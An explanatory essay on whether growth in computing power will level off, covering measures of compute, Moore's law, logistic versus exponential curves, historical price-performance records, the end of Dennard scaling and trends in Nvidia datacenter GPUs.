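# Will growth in computing power level off, and what would further growth make possible?

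## What is being forecast, and how growth that levels off differs from exponential growth

Computing power is the rate at which machines carry out calculations. Engineers often express it in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. The rate has risen by many factors of ten since the first electronic computers, and it is still rising fast. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the GB300, which the chipmaker Nvidia began selling in 2025, delivers roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's P100, launched in 2016, at about 5.5 times the price after adjusting for inflation.

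Some forecasters expect decades more of exponential growth in computing power, while others expect growth to slow soon or computing power to gradually approach a limit. Their disagreement can also seem larger than it is, because "computing power" refers to several quantities that can grow at different rates.

### The quantities behind the name

The simplest measure of computing power is the speed of one machine. Price-performance is the speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, and energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine does per joule of energy. New capacity is the combined speed of all machines sold worldwide in a period, and installed capacity is the combined speed of all machines in existence at a given time.

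A single upgrade can improve a chip's speed, speed per dollar and speed per watt by very different amounts. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at $25,000 and 700 watts, and the newer B300 at $43,000 and 1,400 watts. In 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, the B300 is about 2.5 times as fast, but it delivers only about 1.5 times the speed per dollar and about 1.25 times the speed per watt.

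Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated 8-bit speed of one H100, so a million chips with 2.3 times that speed count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The rating is the maximum on the specification sheet, and real work often runs slower. The count covers chips delivered, whether or not they have been switched on, and does not subtract retired chips. Ignoring retirements matters little while sales grow so fast that the latest two years make up most of the total, but it would matter a good deal if sales stopped growing.

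Operations per second are only one sensible measure of computing power, because inference (running an AI model after its training) also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that, for much the same hardware, capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

The growth rate of computing power depends on which quantity is measured. The speed of a single AI chip has doubled every 2.3 years, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. Performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the capacity sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The record for the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

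### Why the measures can level off at different times

Price-performance can keep improving after chips stop getting faster, because chips can still get cheaper. If price-performance also stops improving, buyers can still get more computing power by spending more on chips.

Installed capacity is the slowest measure to level off because it is a running total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If the stock was 1 at the start of that year, it was 3 at the end, so the year added 2. If every later year also added 2, the stock would rise to 5, 7 and 9, growing by 67%, then 40%, then 29%, even though annual additions stayed the same. The stock stops rising only when retirements match additions. If every machine lasted six years, that would happen at 12, four times the stock at the end of 2025.

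When the amount of computing capacity added each year grows exponentially, total installed capacity soon grows at the same rate, so the difference between the two is easy to miss. Epoch AI, for example, has described "total available computing capacity" as growing 3.3-fold a year, based on a trend fitted to quarterly sales. Using sales to estimate the growth of the total causes little error until sales growth slows, when the two growth rates start to differ.

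New capacity has a simple breakdown of its own. It equals the dollars spent multiplied by the speed each dollar buys, so the growth factors multiply too:

**growth in new capacity = growth in spending × growth in price-performance**

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reported that new capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold. Dividing the first by the second implies that spending was growing about 1.7-fold a year, though this estimate is rough because the two trends start a year apart.

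The mix of spending and price-performance behind this growth can change quickly. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates put spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars, at about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Spending tripled in 2024, while price-performance rose only 23%. Data for some chipmakers begin only in 2024, which slightly exaggerates that year's jump in spending. In 2025 spending rose 63% and price-performance rose 91%, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. New capacity more than tripled in both years, mostly through spending in 2024 and mostly through better chips in 2025. Anyone who extrapolates only the total assumes, perhaps without noticing, that one of the two will keep making up for the other.

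### Moore's law

Moore's law, the best-known regularity in computing, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches from which engineers build a chip's circuits, and their number is not directly one of the five measures. The law is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel.

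Moore (1965) was writing about cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip. So at any given time, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore observed that it had been doubling every year and expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. His trend line ran through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's short history of the prediction, *1965*.

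Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, divided the growth into its sources. The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, or sixteen doublings. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He saw no reason for chip size or line width to stop improving soon, but reducing wasted surface could add only perhaps another factor of four. He therefore forecast that doubling would slow to about every two years by the end of the decade. This is consistent with the earlier rates of improvement in chip size and line width, which by themselves would double the number of components about every 1.7 years. Moore could predict the slowdown before it appeared in the overall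 curve because he saw that one of the three sources of growth was near its limit.

Moore's law describes how many components fit on a chip at an economical price. It is not a law of nature, and it contains no end date. It also doesn't determine how fast a chip runs, how much energy it uses or how many chips the world buys. People often treat it as a law of speed because smaller circuits did run faster. Moore pointed out in 1965 that shrinking circuits allowed higher speed for the same power per unit of area, but this effect is separate from Moore's law and could fail while the number of components kept doubling. Price-performance could also stall if a chip with twice the transistors cost twice as much.

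### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it doubles in a constant time. With a starting value y₀ and a doubling time T, its value after t years is

**y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/T)**

In the equivalent form y₀e^(kt), the growth rate k is 0.693/T. The curve has no ceiling. Name any level, however high, and there is a date on which the exponential passes it. Halving the growth rate only postpones the date. So a forecast that computing power will saturate cannot mean that it will follow a slower exponential. It has to mean that growth will leave the exponential path altogether. (Growth can leave that path upwards as well, and some fits to historical records are superexponential, with a doubling time that shrinks.)

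Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that an exponential is often a good model of the start of a compounding process which later meets a limiting factor and turns out to have been the beginning of an S-curve. The standard S-curve is the logistic. It adds one term to the rule for exponential growth:

**dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)**

Here L is the ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, call the part in brackets the damping term. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost purely exponential. As y approaches L the bracket shrinks towards zero, and growth stops. The solution is

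**y(t) = L / (1 + (L/y₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T))**

where T is now the doubling time at the start.

Suppose some measure of computing power initially doubles every two years and levels off at 1,000 times its current value. The table compares this logistic curve with a plain exponential and with a logistic curve whose ceiling is ten times higher.

| Years from now | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
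|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 26 | 8,192 | 891 | 4,500 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,660 |

After 10 years the curve with the lower ceiling is about 3% below the exponential. After 16 years it is 20% below, and after 20 years it is at half the exponential's value and about half its own ceiling. By then the growth rate has halved, so the doubling time has risen from two years to four, yet the amount added each year is the largest it will ever be.

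Raising the ceiling tenfold delays all this by about 6.6 years, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings of two years each. The same reasoning gives a rule for any limit. Headroom is the factor by which a quantity can still grow before it meets the limit, and

**years left = doubling time × log₂(headroom)**

If computing power now doubles every two years and can grow 1,000-fold before reaching its limit, exponential growth would reach that limit in about 20 years. A logistic curve would be about halfway to the limit by then and already slowing.

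The date when growth levels off depends on the logarithm of the headroom, so a large error about the ceiling shifts that date only modestly. An error about the doubling time shifts it more. If the doubling time is three years rather than two, 20 years become 30, which is a bigger change than a tenfold error about the ceiling would cause. With a doubling every nine months, an extra factor of ten in headroom lasts only two and a half years. But a tenfold error about the ceiling is still a tenfold error about how much computing power there will eventually be.

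### Why early data hardly reveal a ceiling

A 3% gap after ten years would be hard to detect in real data, because most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. In the worked example, the exponential exceeds the logistic by that factor only from year 18, two years before the midpoint. A long series of estimates can reveal a change of slope sooner than any single estimate, but only if the errors do not drift along with the trend.

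Better measurement would not necessarily show where growth will level off. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves in which nothing slows growth until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Up to that point, curves with different ceilings coincide, so even infinitely many perfect observations could not tell them apart. Real growth may well behave like this, for instance if it is unconstrained until some input such as electricity becomes scarce. Ordinary logistic curves pose a similar but milder problem. Early data give a good estimate of the growth rate but little information about the ceiling, and after the midpoint the reverse is true.

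Forecasters who fit an S-curve anyway tend to predict that growth will level off too early. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits usually put the turning point close to the present and drift towards a ceiling of about twice the current level. They cite the long run of forecasts that world oil production was about to peak. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay from May 2026, adds the repeated official forecasts that yearly solar power installations would level off, made while installations kept growing. The essay accepts that every exponential ends, but criticises people for placing the end at whatever moment they happen to be doing the analysis.

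*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves a limit on how early the final number of buyers can be estimated, using a standard model of how products spread in which people buy mainly because others have. If N people will eventually buy and m have been observed buying so far, the squared relative error of any unbiased estimate of N is at least of the order of N²/m³, so a usable estimate needs more than about N^(2/3) buyers. For a million eventual buyers, that is around 10,000, or 1%. Because early growth is exponential, reaching that 1% takes two-thirds of the time until sales peak. The growth rate is much easier to estimate.

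The two-thirds figure does not apply directly to computing power, which is not a count of customers. The theorem assumes that forecasters already know the shape of the curve, which makes their task easier. Baek and colleagues point out that the limit does not apply to someone with independent information about the final size of the market. For computing power, such information would be evidence about the ceiling from physics, engineering or budgets rather than from the growth record.

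## What records from 1850 to 2010 show

Records of past growth in computing power provide little evidence about a ceiling, but they can show how steady growth has been, and forecasts of decades more growth are often based on that steadiness. The longest record, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), includes speeds and prices for 253 computing devices. It begins with clerks adding columns of figures by hand and ends with the personal computers of 2006.

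### From clerks to microprocessors

No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, chained several together. One unit of his index is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Up to about 1944 the index relies on the time a device takes to add, because nearly all commercial machines did nothing else. To compare these with later machines, Nordhaus used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

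**computing power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)**

The top line measures how much information one instruction handles, in bits. The bottom line is the average time per operation for a machine that does seven additions for every multiplication. For computers from the 1940s to the early 1970s, Nordhaus also drew on an index by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which includes the time for input and output. He used counts of instructions per second for machines up to the 1980s and, from 1993, the SPEC benchmarks, which time real programs for tasks such as compiling, chess and fluid dynamics. Reference machines such as the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer, connect the scales. By convention the VAX runs one million instructions per second, and Nordhaus rated it at about 150 million times manual speed.

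Errors could accumulate along such a chain. To check, a colleague of Nordhaus ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer, and Nordhaus put the times directly into Moravec's formula. The result was 470 billion times manual speed, close to the chained index's 410 billion, though this tests only arithmetic. The index matches modern benchmarks less closely. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar grew 52% a year on *PC World* magazine's tests and 62% a year on Nordhaus's index, which compounds to a gap of about 2.7 times over the decade. That gap hardly affects a total in the trillions, but it matters when estimating a single decade's growth rate. Nordhaus suspected that the index, if anything, understates progress, because early machines could not do many of today's tasks.

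Nordhaus put the total gain since manual arithmetic at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the measure. From 1850 to 2006, speed rose about 2 trillion-fold and speed per inflation-adjusted dollar about 7 trillion-fold. Relative to wages, which rose faster than prices, computation became about 73 trillion times cheaper. The gain per dollar averages to a doubling about every three and a half years, but no part of the record matches that average. Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of the price of computing power and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years afterward. The rates below are continuous, like k in the formula for exponential growth, so the halving time is 0.693 divided by the rate.

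| Period | Yearly fall in the real price of computing power | Years for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 |

The decline before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The accelerations in 1945 and 1985 are clear, but the other changes of slope could be noise. Nordhaus estimated that the main break most likely came in 1944, though the neighbouring years fit nearly as well. Around that time engineers were moving from wheels and levers to relays and vacuum tubes, and soon afterwards to stored programs. Rapid growth therefore began about twenty years before Moore wrote about chips, and it did not at first depend on shrinking transistors.

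Nordhaus could not explain why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s. In his medians by decade, the speed of the median machine only doubled between the 1970s and the 1980s, while the cost of a unit of computing power fell about twelvefold, probably because small, cheap personal computers were entering the sample. Speed alone therefore understates the progress made over that period.

Nordhaus roughly estimated that the United States had about 0.001 manual equivalents of computing power per hour worked in 1900, about one by the middle of the century, and about a trillion by 2005. At one manual equivalent per hour worked, the country's machines could calculate roughly as fast as its whole workforce could by hand. Nordhaus saw no slowdown up to 2006. Coyle and Hampton extended this work to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) and found that costs began falling more slowly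 only in the mid-2010s.

### Seven technologies in succession

The devices in Nordhaus's study belong to seven technologies: manual arithmetic, mechanical calculators (from about 1623 to 1945), electromechanical calculators (1902 to 1950), relays (1939 to 1944), vacuum tubes (1942 to 1961), separate transistors (1956 to 1979) and microprocessors (from 1971). Because of this succession, people often expect another technology to replace microprocessors when they stop improving. A forum essay, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, argues that each technology follows its own S-curve while the record as a whole accelerates. On this view, a trend fitted only to recent graphics chips describes one S-curve and misses the larger pattern. The essay concedes that the pattern may have ended in 2023 if no new technology takes over.

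The history shows that growth can outlast the technology behind it. Computing kept getting cheaper after vacuum tubes disappeared from new computers around 1960. The history is weaker evidence about the next replacement, because six replacements make a small sample and a new technology does not guarantee fast growth. For example, Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold improvement from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s.

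Successive technologies also overlapped. Transistor computers were on sale about five years before the last tube machine in the sample, and microprocessors appeared eight years before the last machine with separate transistors. Engineers never had to wait for a successor after the old technology stalled. If the same pattern holds, the successor to microprocessors should be in use in commercial machines some years before microprocessors stop improving.

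Most of the gain came from improving a technology rather than replacing it. Nordhaus's medians imply that the cost of computing power fell about 3 trillion-fold between manual arithmetic and the machines of 2000 to 2006. The drop after the 1970s was about 4 million-fold, slightly more than half of the total on a logarithmic scale. Nearly all progress in that period took place within microprocessors descended from the Intel 4004 of 1971. Tubes and separate transistors each lasted about two decades in Nordhaus's sample, while microprocessors have lasted more than five. A successor would therefore have to overtake a far more refined technology than any earlier newcomer did.

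### Faster than a constant exponential

Nordhaus described the record as slow growth, a break and then fast growth, but the same data might instead come from growth that was speeding up all along. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) compared such descriptions using data that Koh and Magee, two researchers on technological progress, had published in 2006. The data cover storing information, transmitting it and calculating. Each task has one series for performance and another that takes cost into account, and five of the six series reach back to the nineteenth century. Each series includes only machines that beat every earlier machine on its measure.

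Nagy and colleagues fitted each series with the curve

**y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)**

Here α and β set the level and the pace, and the shape parameter λ determines whether the doubling time changes. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α + βt). The doubling time lengthens if λ is positive and shrinks by 0.693 × |λ| years every year if λ is negative. The model also allows errors in neighbouring years to be correlated, so that a few good years in a row don't count as several independent pieces of evidence.

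In all six series, λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin. So none of them fits constant exponential growth, and their doubling times have been getting shorter.

This result concerns exponential growth in the strict sense, but many writers use "exponential" for any very fast growth. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, trace a public quarrel to this ambiguity. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi had criticised claims that computing follows exponential trends, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil replied as though Tuomi had called the growth linear, which he had not.

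### Why a hyperbola must break

With a negative λ, the fitted curve is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. In the simplest case, λ = −1, suppose a quantity now equals 1 and will reach infinity in 40 years. It doubles to 2 after 20 years, to 4 after another 10, to 8 after another 5 and to 16 after another 2.5. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. When λ is closer to zero, each doubling takes a smaller share of the remaining time, but the total time is still finite. The doubling time reaches zero in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β.

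No machine can have infinite speed, so if the hyperbola describes the past correctly, growth must depart from it before the year in which the curve reaches infinity. An exponential is finite on every date, so growth never has to depart from it for mathematical reasons alone.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, illustrate the point with world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that a hyperbola fitted past population growth very well, and calculated that the curve would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. By 2011 the population was already falling below the curve, mostly because people were having fewer children.

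The mathematics doesn't determine when growth leaves the hyperbola or what follows. Nagy and colleagues found their estimates of the final year much too uncertain to be useful. Growth also need not level off after leaving the hyperbola. It could settle into a plain exponential at its latest doubling time, and computing power would then keep rising by factors of ten for as long as other limits allowed.

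### Three curves that fit equally well

Nagy and colleagues then compared the hyperbola with two alternatives. One joins two exponentials at a date that the fitting procedure chooses. The other is Kurzweil's proposed double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Curves with more adjustable parameters fit better almost automatically, so they used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises each extra parameter.

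The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. But the differences were too small to rank these three curves. Only the plain exponential was clearly worse, both against the hyperbola and, in a separate test, against the joined exponentials.

The three curves nearly coincide over the period with data, but their forecasts differ greatly. Joined exponentials continue at the most recent doubling time, a double exponential keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite, and a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. None of the three levels off, so the study did not test whether a curve with a ceiling would fit.

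In assessing their own method, Nagy and colleagues pointed out that anyone who allows one break has no reason to rule out another in the future. They also warned that a curve that fits past data closely may not predict well, even with a penalty for extra parameters. A stronger test would fit each curve to the early part of a series and compare its forecast with the later data.

Studying only record-setting machines spares researchers from tracking every computer, but a series of records can never fall, and stagnation appears only as a gap between points. An entry that is too high by mistake becomes a record and excludes later machines that actually set records. Nagy and colleagues dropped a machine from 2001 after Magee confirmed that its figures were wrong.

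Record speeds can also rise partly because builders spend more. The speed series mixes personal computers with supercomputers, which can be made faster by adding processors. The fastest machine of November 2006, IBM's Blue Gene/L, had 131,072 of them. Nordhaus calculated that an earlier IBM supercomputer cost about 34 times as much per unit of speed as a Dell PC of 2004. The series measured per dollar are therefore better evidence of technical progress.

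### Where the datasets disagree

Much of the case for steady acceleration depends on the years before 1940, where the data are weakest. Nordhaus found information on 32 technologies from that period and considered only 12 reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three. Before the war, the whole improvement over manual work was perhaps tenfold, so an error of that size amounts to nearly half the growth on a logarithmic scale. It matters little after 1945, when performance grew by a factor of many billions.

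Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, found faster pre-war growth than Nordhaus did. He estimated a thousandfold gain over manual methods from 1900 to 1940, then a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980. Those figures imply a doubling every four years and then every two, which looks like gradual acceleration, whereas Nordhaus's nearly flat start looks like a sudden break. Part of the difference may arise because Moravec measured speed per $1,000 of computer, while Nordhaus also included operating costs. Both accounts show faster growth after 1940, but how abruptly it changed remains unsettled. Knowing that would help to distinguish a hyperbola from two joined exponentials.

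The datasets agree better for the period since the 1940s. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several and finds that instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold about every five to five and a half years. For floating-point operations, the better of its two long-run estimates is tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 60 years, tenfold growth every five years gives a trillionfold gain, while tenfold growth every 7.7 years gives less than a hundred-millionfold, so the estimated gain can differ by a factor of about 10,000 depending only on which operation is counted.

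The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because the studies share data. AI Impacts notes that both Nordhaus's earlier work and Koh and Magee's series draw heavily on Moravec. A survey by Sandberg and Bostrom relies instead on prices and speeds that John McCallum compiled, but Nordhaus also used McCallum's performance data in his 2007 study.

AI Impacts found a stranger discrepancy in *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), the first version of the study, which had 107 devices. The vertical axis of its main chart appears to be about seven orders of magnitude away from Moravec's figures. The underlying data have a similar problem, according to *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset*, but AI Impacts did not investigate the cause. If the error multiplies every value by the same factor, it doesn't affect growth rates or total gains, but dollar prices read off the chart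 would be unreliable. The growth rates look sound. The 2001 paper gives a compound rate of 55% a year from 1940 onwards, which equals a continuous rate of 44%. This is almost the same as the 45% that Nordhaus reported for the period since 1945 after more than doubling the number of devices.

### Operations per unit of energy

Computers have also become more energy-efficient. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) measured how many computations a machine can do per kilowatt-hour at full load. Their series starts in 1946 with ENIAC, an early vacuum-tube computer. From then until 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a roughly trillionfold gain.

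In the tube era, up to 1958, efficiency doubled every 1.35 years. Heat made tubes unreliable, so designers had reason to cut power. Changes that made circuits faster, such as smaller tubes and lower currents, also saved electricity. Later, as transistors shrank, they became cheaper and faster and used less power. In personal computers from 1975 to 2009, speed doubled every 1.50 years and efficiency every 1.52, so the power a PC drew at full load hardly changed while its speed rose by several orders of magnitude.

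Koomey and colleagues took most of their performance data from Nordhaus, so these figures do not independently confirm the growth in speed. The power measurements are new, but they vary widely. Around 1960, when tube and transistor machines were on sale together, the most efficient computers were about 100 times as efficient as the least efficient.

The long trend also hid a slowdown after 2000. Koomey's later re-analysis of the same data, *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years since then. At that rate, it rose about 11-fold between 2000 and 2009, compared with about 53-fold at the old rate. This fivefold shortfall is easy to miss on a chart that spans a factor of a trillion, and the 2011 paper still projected that efficiency would go on doubling about every year and a half.

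## What chip records since 2005 show

Energy efficiency improved more slowly after 2000 for a well-understood reason. For about three decades, engineers had followed a set of rules called Dennard scaling, which made transistors smaller, faster and more energy-efficient together. The rules stopped working in the mid-2000s, and chip designers had to find other ways to increase speed. They succeeded to a large extent, but some of these gains came from changes that can be made only once.

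### Smaller transistors without extra heat

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published the rules for shrinking transistors. Transistors give off heat, and *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, points out that a chip with ever more of them would eventually melt. The rules avoided this by making each transistor use less power as it shrank.

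A transistor uses power mainly when it switches:

**power per transistor ≈ capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency**

Capacitance is the charge the transistor must move for each volt, and the clock frequency is the number of steps the chip takes per second. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former length, each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. The capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its former value, and engineers lower the voltage by the same factor to keep the electric field inside the transistor unchanged. The transistor switches faster, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. With twice as many transistors at half the power each, the chip runs faster and gives off the same heat per square millimetre.

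| Change per generation | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed, clock still rising | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Heat per area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns off when the voltage on its control terminal drops below a threshold, and this threshold has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But a little current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and this leakage grows roughly tenfold each time the threshold is lowered by a tenth of a volt. By the mid-2000s, leakage used a large share of a chip's power. Supply voltages, which had been 5 volts in the 1980s, stalled at around 1 volt. After that, continuing to raise the clock speed would have doubled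 the heat per area with each generation.

Clock speeds have risen little since 2004. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740 kilohertz and used half a watt, according to *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012). By the end of 2004, Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times the speed of the 4004. Two decades later, the fastest desktop chips reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, only 1.6 times the 2004 speed.

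Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. A core with a slower clock can run at a lower voltage, and cutting both by 15% reduces its power to 0.85³, or 61%, of the original level. Two such cores can do 1.7 times the work of the original core with 1.23 times the power, but programmers have to divide the work between them. If 5% of a program must run in sequence, it can run at most 20 times as fast as on one core, however many cores it uses.

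Designers also turned to specialised chips. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in a computer, spends much of its energy fetching and scheduling instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) applies one instruction to many numbers at once, so it spends less of this energy per calculation. Since 2017 Nvidia has added tensor cores to its GPUs, which are circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, while a first-generation tensor core did 64 of each. AI models gained more than most other software because their computation consists largely of such multiplications.

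### Transistors per CPU

Transistor counts have fallen behind Moore's law, at least for CPUs. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) presented the first results from a new processor database in October 2026 and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". The key graph plots the average number of transistors per CPU for each year from 1975 to 2025 and compares a line fitted to those averages with a line that doubles every two years.

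MIT released the full processor database on 17 November 2026. *MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026) describes how it covers both CPUs and GPUs and builds on earlier collections from Stanford and elsewhere. Koomey's announcements give no doubling time, but a slightly longer doubling time would produce a large shortfall over several decades. Doubling every two years for 50 years multiplies a count by 34 million, while doubling every 2.2 years multiplies it by 7 million, about a fifth as much.

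As with energy efficiency, a fivefold shortfall in transistor counts is easy to miss on a chart that spans decades, so the same history can also look like a success for Moore's law. Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2026) is one such chart. It uses counts that the engineer Karl Rupp collected, and it links to an article whose title credits the law with fifty years of accurate prediction.

The choice of average may also matter. Koomey used a geometric mean, which gives considerable weight to small, cheap chips. For one chip with a billion transistors and another with 100 billion, the geometric mean is 10 billion. The average can therefore fall behind the law while the largest chips stay closer to it. A single line fitted to all 50 years also cannot show when the slowdown began, because it blends the fast decades with the slow ones.

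### Nvidia's datacenter GPUs

GPU speed has grown much faster. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected specifications for 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential trend to each measure, first for all the chips and then for only the fastest chip of each year.

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits, a 32-bit number about seven and a 16-bit number about three. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers to keep rounding errors from building up, but AI models work well with far fewer digits.

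| Measure | Yearly growth, all chips | Doubling time, all chips (years) | Doubling time, fastest chip each year (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 64-bit speed | 20–40% | 2.05–3.79 | 2.0 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 | 2.68 |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 | 3.39 |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 | 8.45 |

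The 16-bit speed of the fastest chips grew 69% a year, slightly more slowly than the performance of Intel's desktop processors grew in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still worked. These are peak speeds, calculated at a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it overheats.

The range for 64-bit speed arises because chips with many 64-bit units per cluster of cores improved by 40% a year and those with few by 20%. Since the H100 of 2022, Nvidia has cut 64-bit speed to make room for AI arithmetic. AMD's best GPU of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in 64-bit arithmetic, so the cut was a commercial choice rather than a technical necessity.

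Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its main memory, has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. In 2016 Nvidia began stacking memory chips close to the processor, a design called high-bandwidth memory. The best bandwidth jumped from 333 to 732 gigabytes per second between two successive chip designs, and it has grown faster since then than it did with the older kind of memory. Even so, the number of 16-bit operations the fastest chips can perform per byte of bandwidth rose 30% a year between 2007 and 2025, or more than a hundredfold in total. A program that once kept the arithmetic units busy may now leave most of them idle until data arrives.

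A program that runs a language model is often of this kind, because the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) for each new token, or piece of text. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a specialised chip, breaks down the 3.85 milliseconds that a general-purpose chip needs per token for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose weights occupy 16 gigabytes. About 2.8 milliseconds depend on the size of the model and the rest is fixed, but neither part is time spent on arithmetic. Doubling the arithmetic speed alone would therefore speed up this task very little.

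Newer manufacturing processes don't remove the imbalance between the energy used for arithmetic and the energy used to move data. According to *Exstill*, the energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, while the energy needed to access small memories on the chip fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. The energy needed to send a signal along a given length of wire fell by a factor of less than two.

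### Gains that run out

Moore predicted the slowdown of 1975 by dividing past growth into its sources and finding that one was nearly used up. The same approach works for Huang's law, a claim about the speed of AI chips named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In its 2024 version, the claim is that the speed of Nvidia's AI chips rose 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200.

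The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers. Halving the precision twice accounts for a factor of about four. Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a shortcut that works only if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Easier arithmetic therefore accounts for three of the ten doublings, which leaves a factor of about 130. The other seven doublings came partly from the introduction of tensor cores and a second piece of silicon in each package. Huang's law implies growth of 138% a year, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found at most 73% for any of their measures, even with sparsity.

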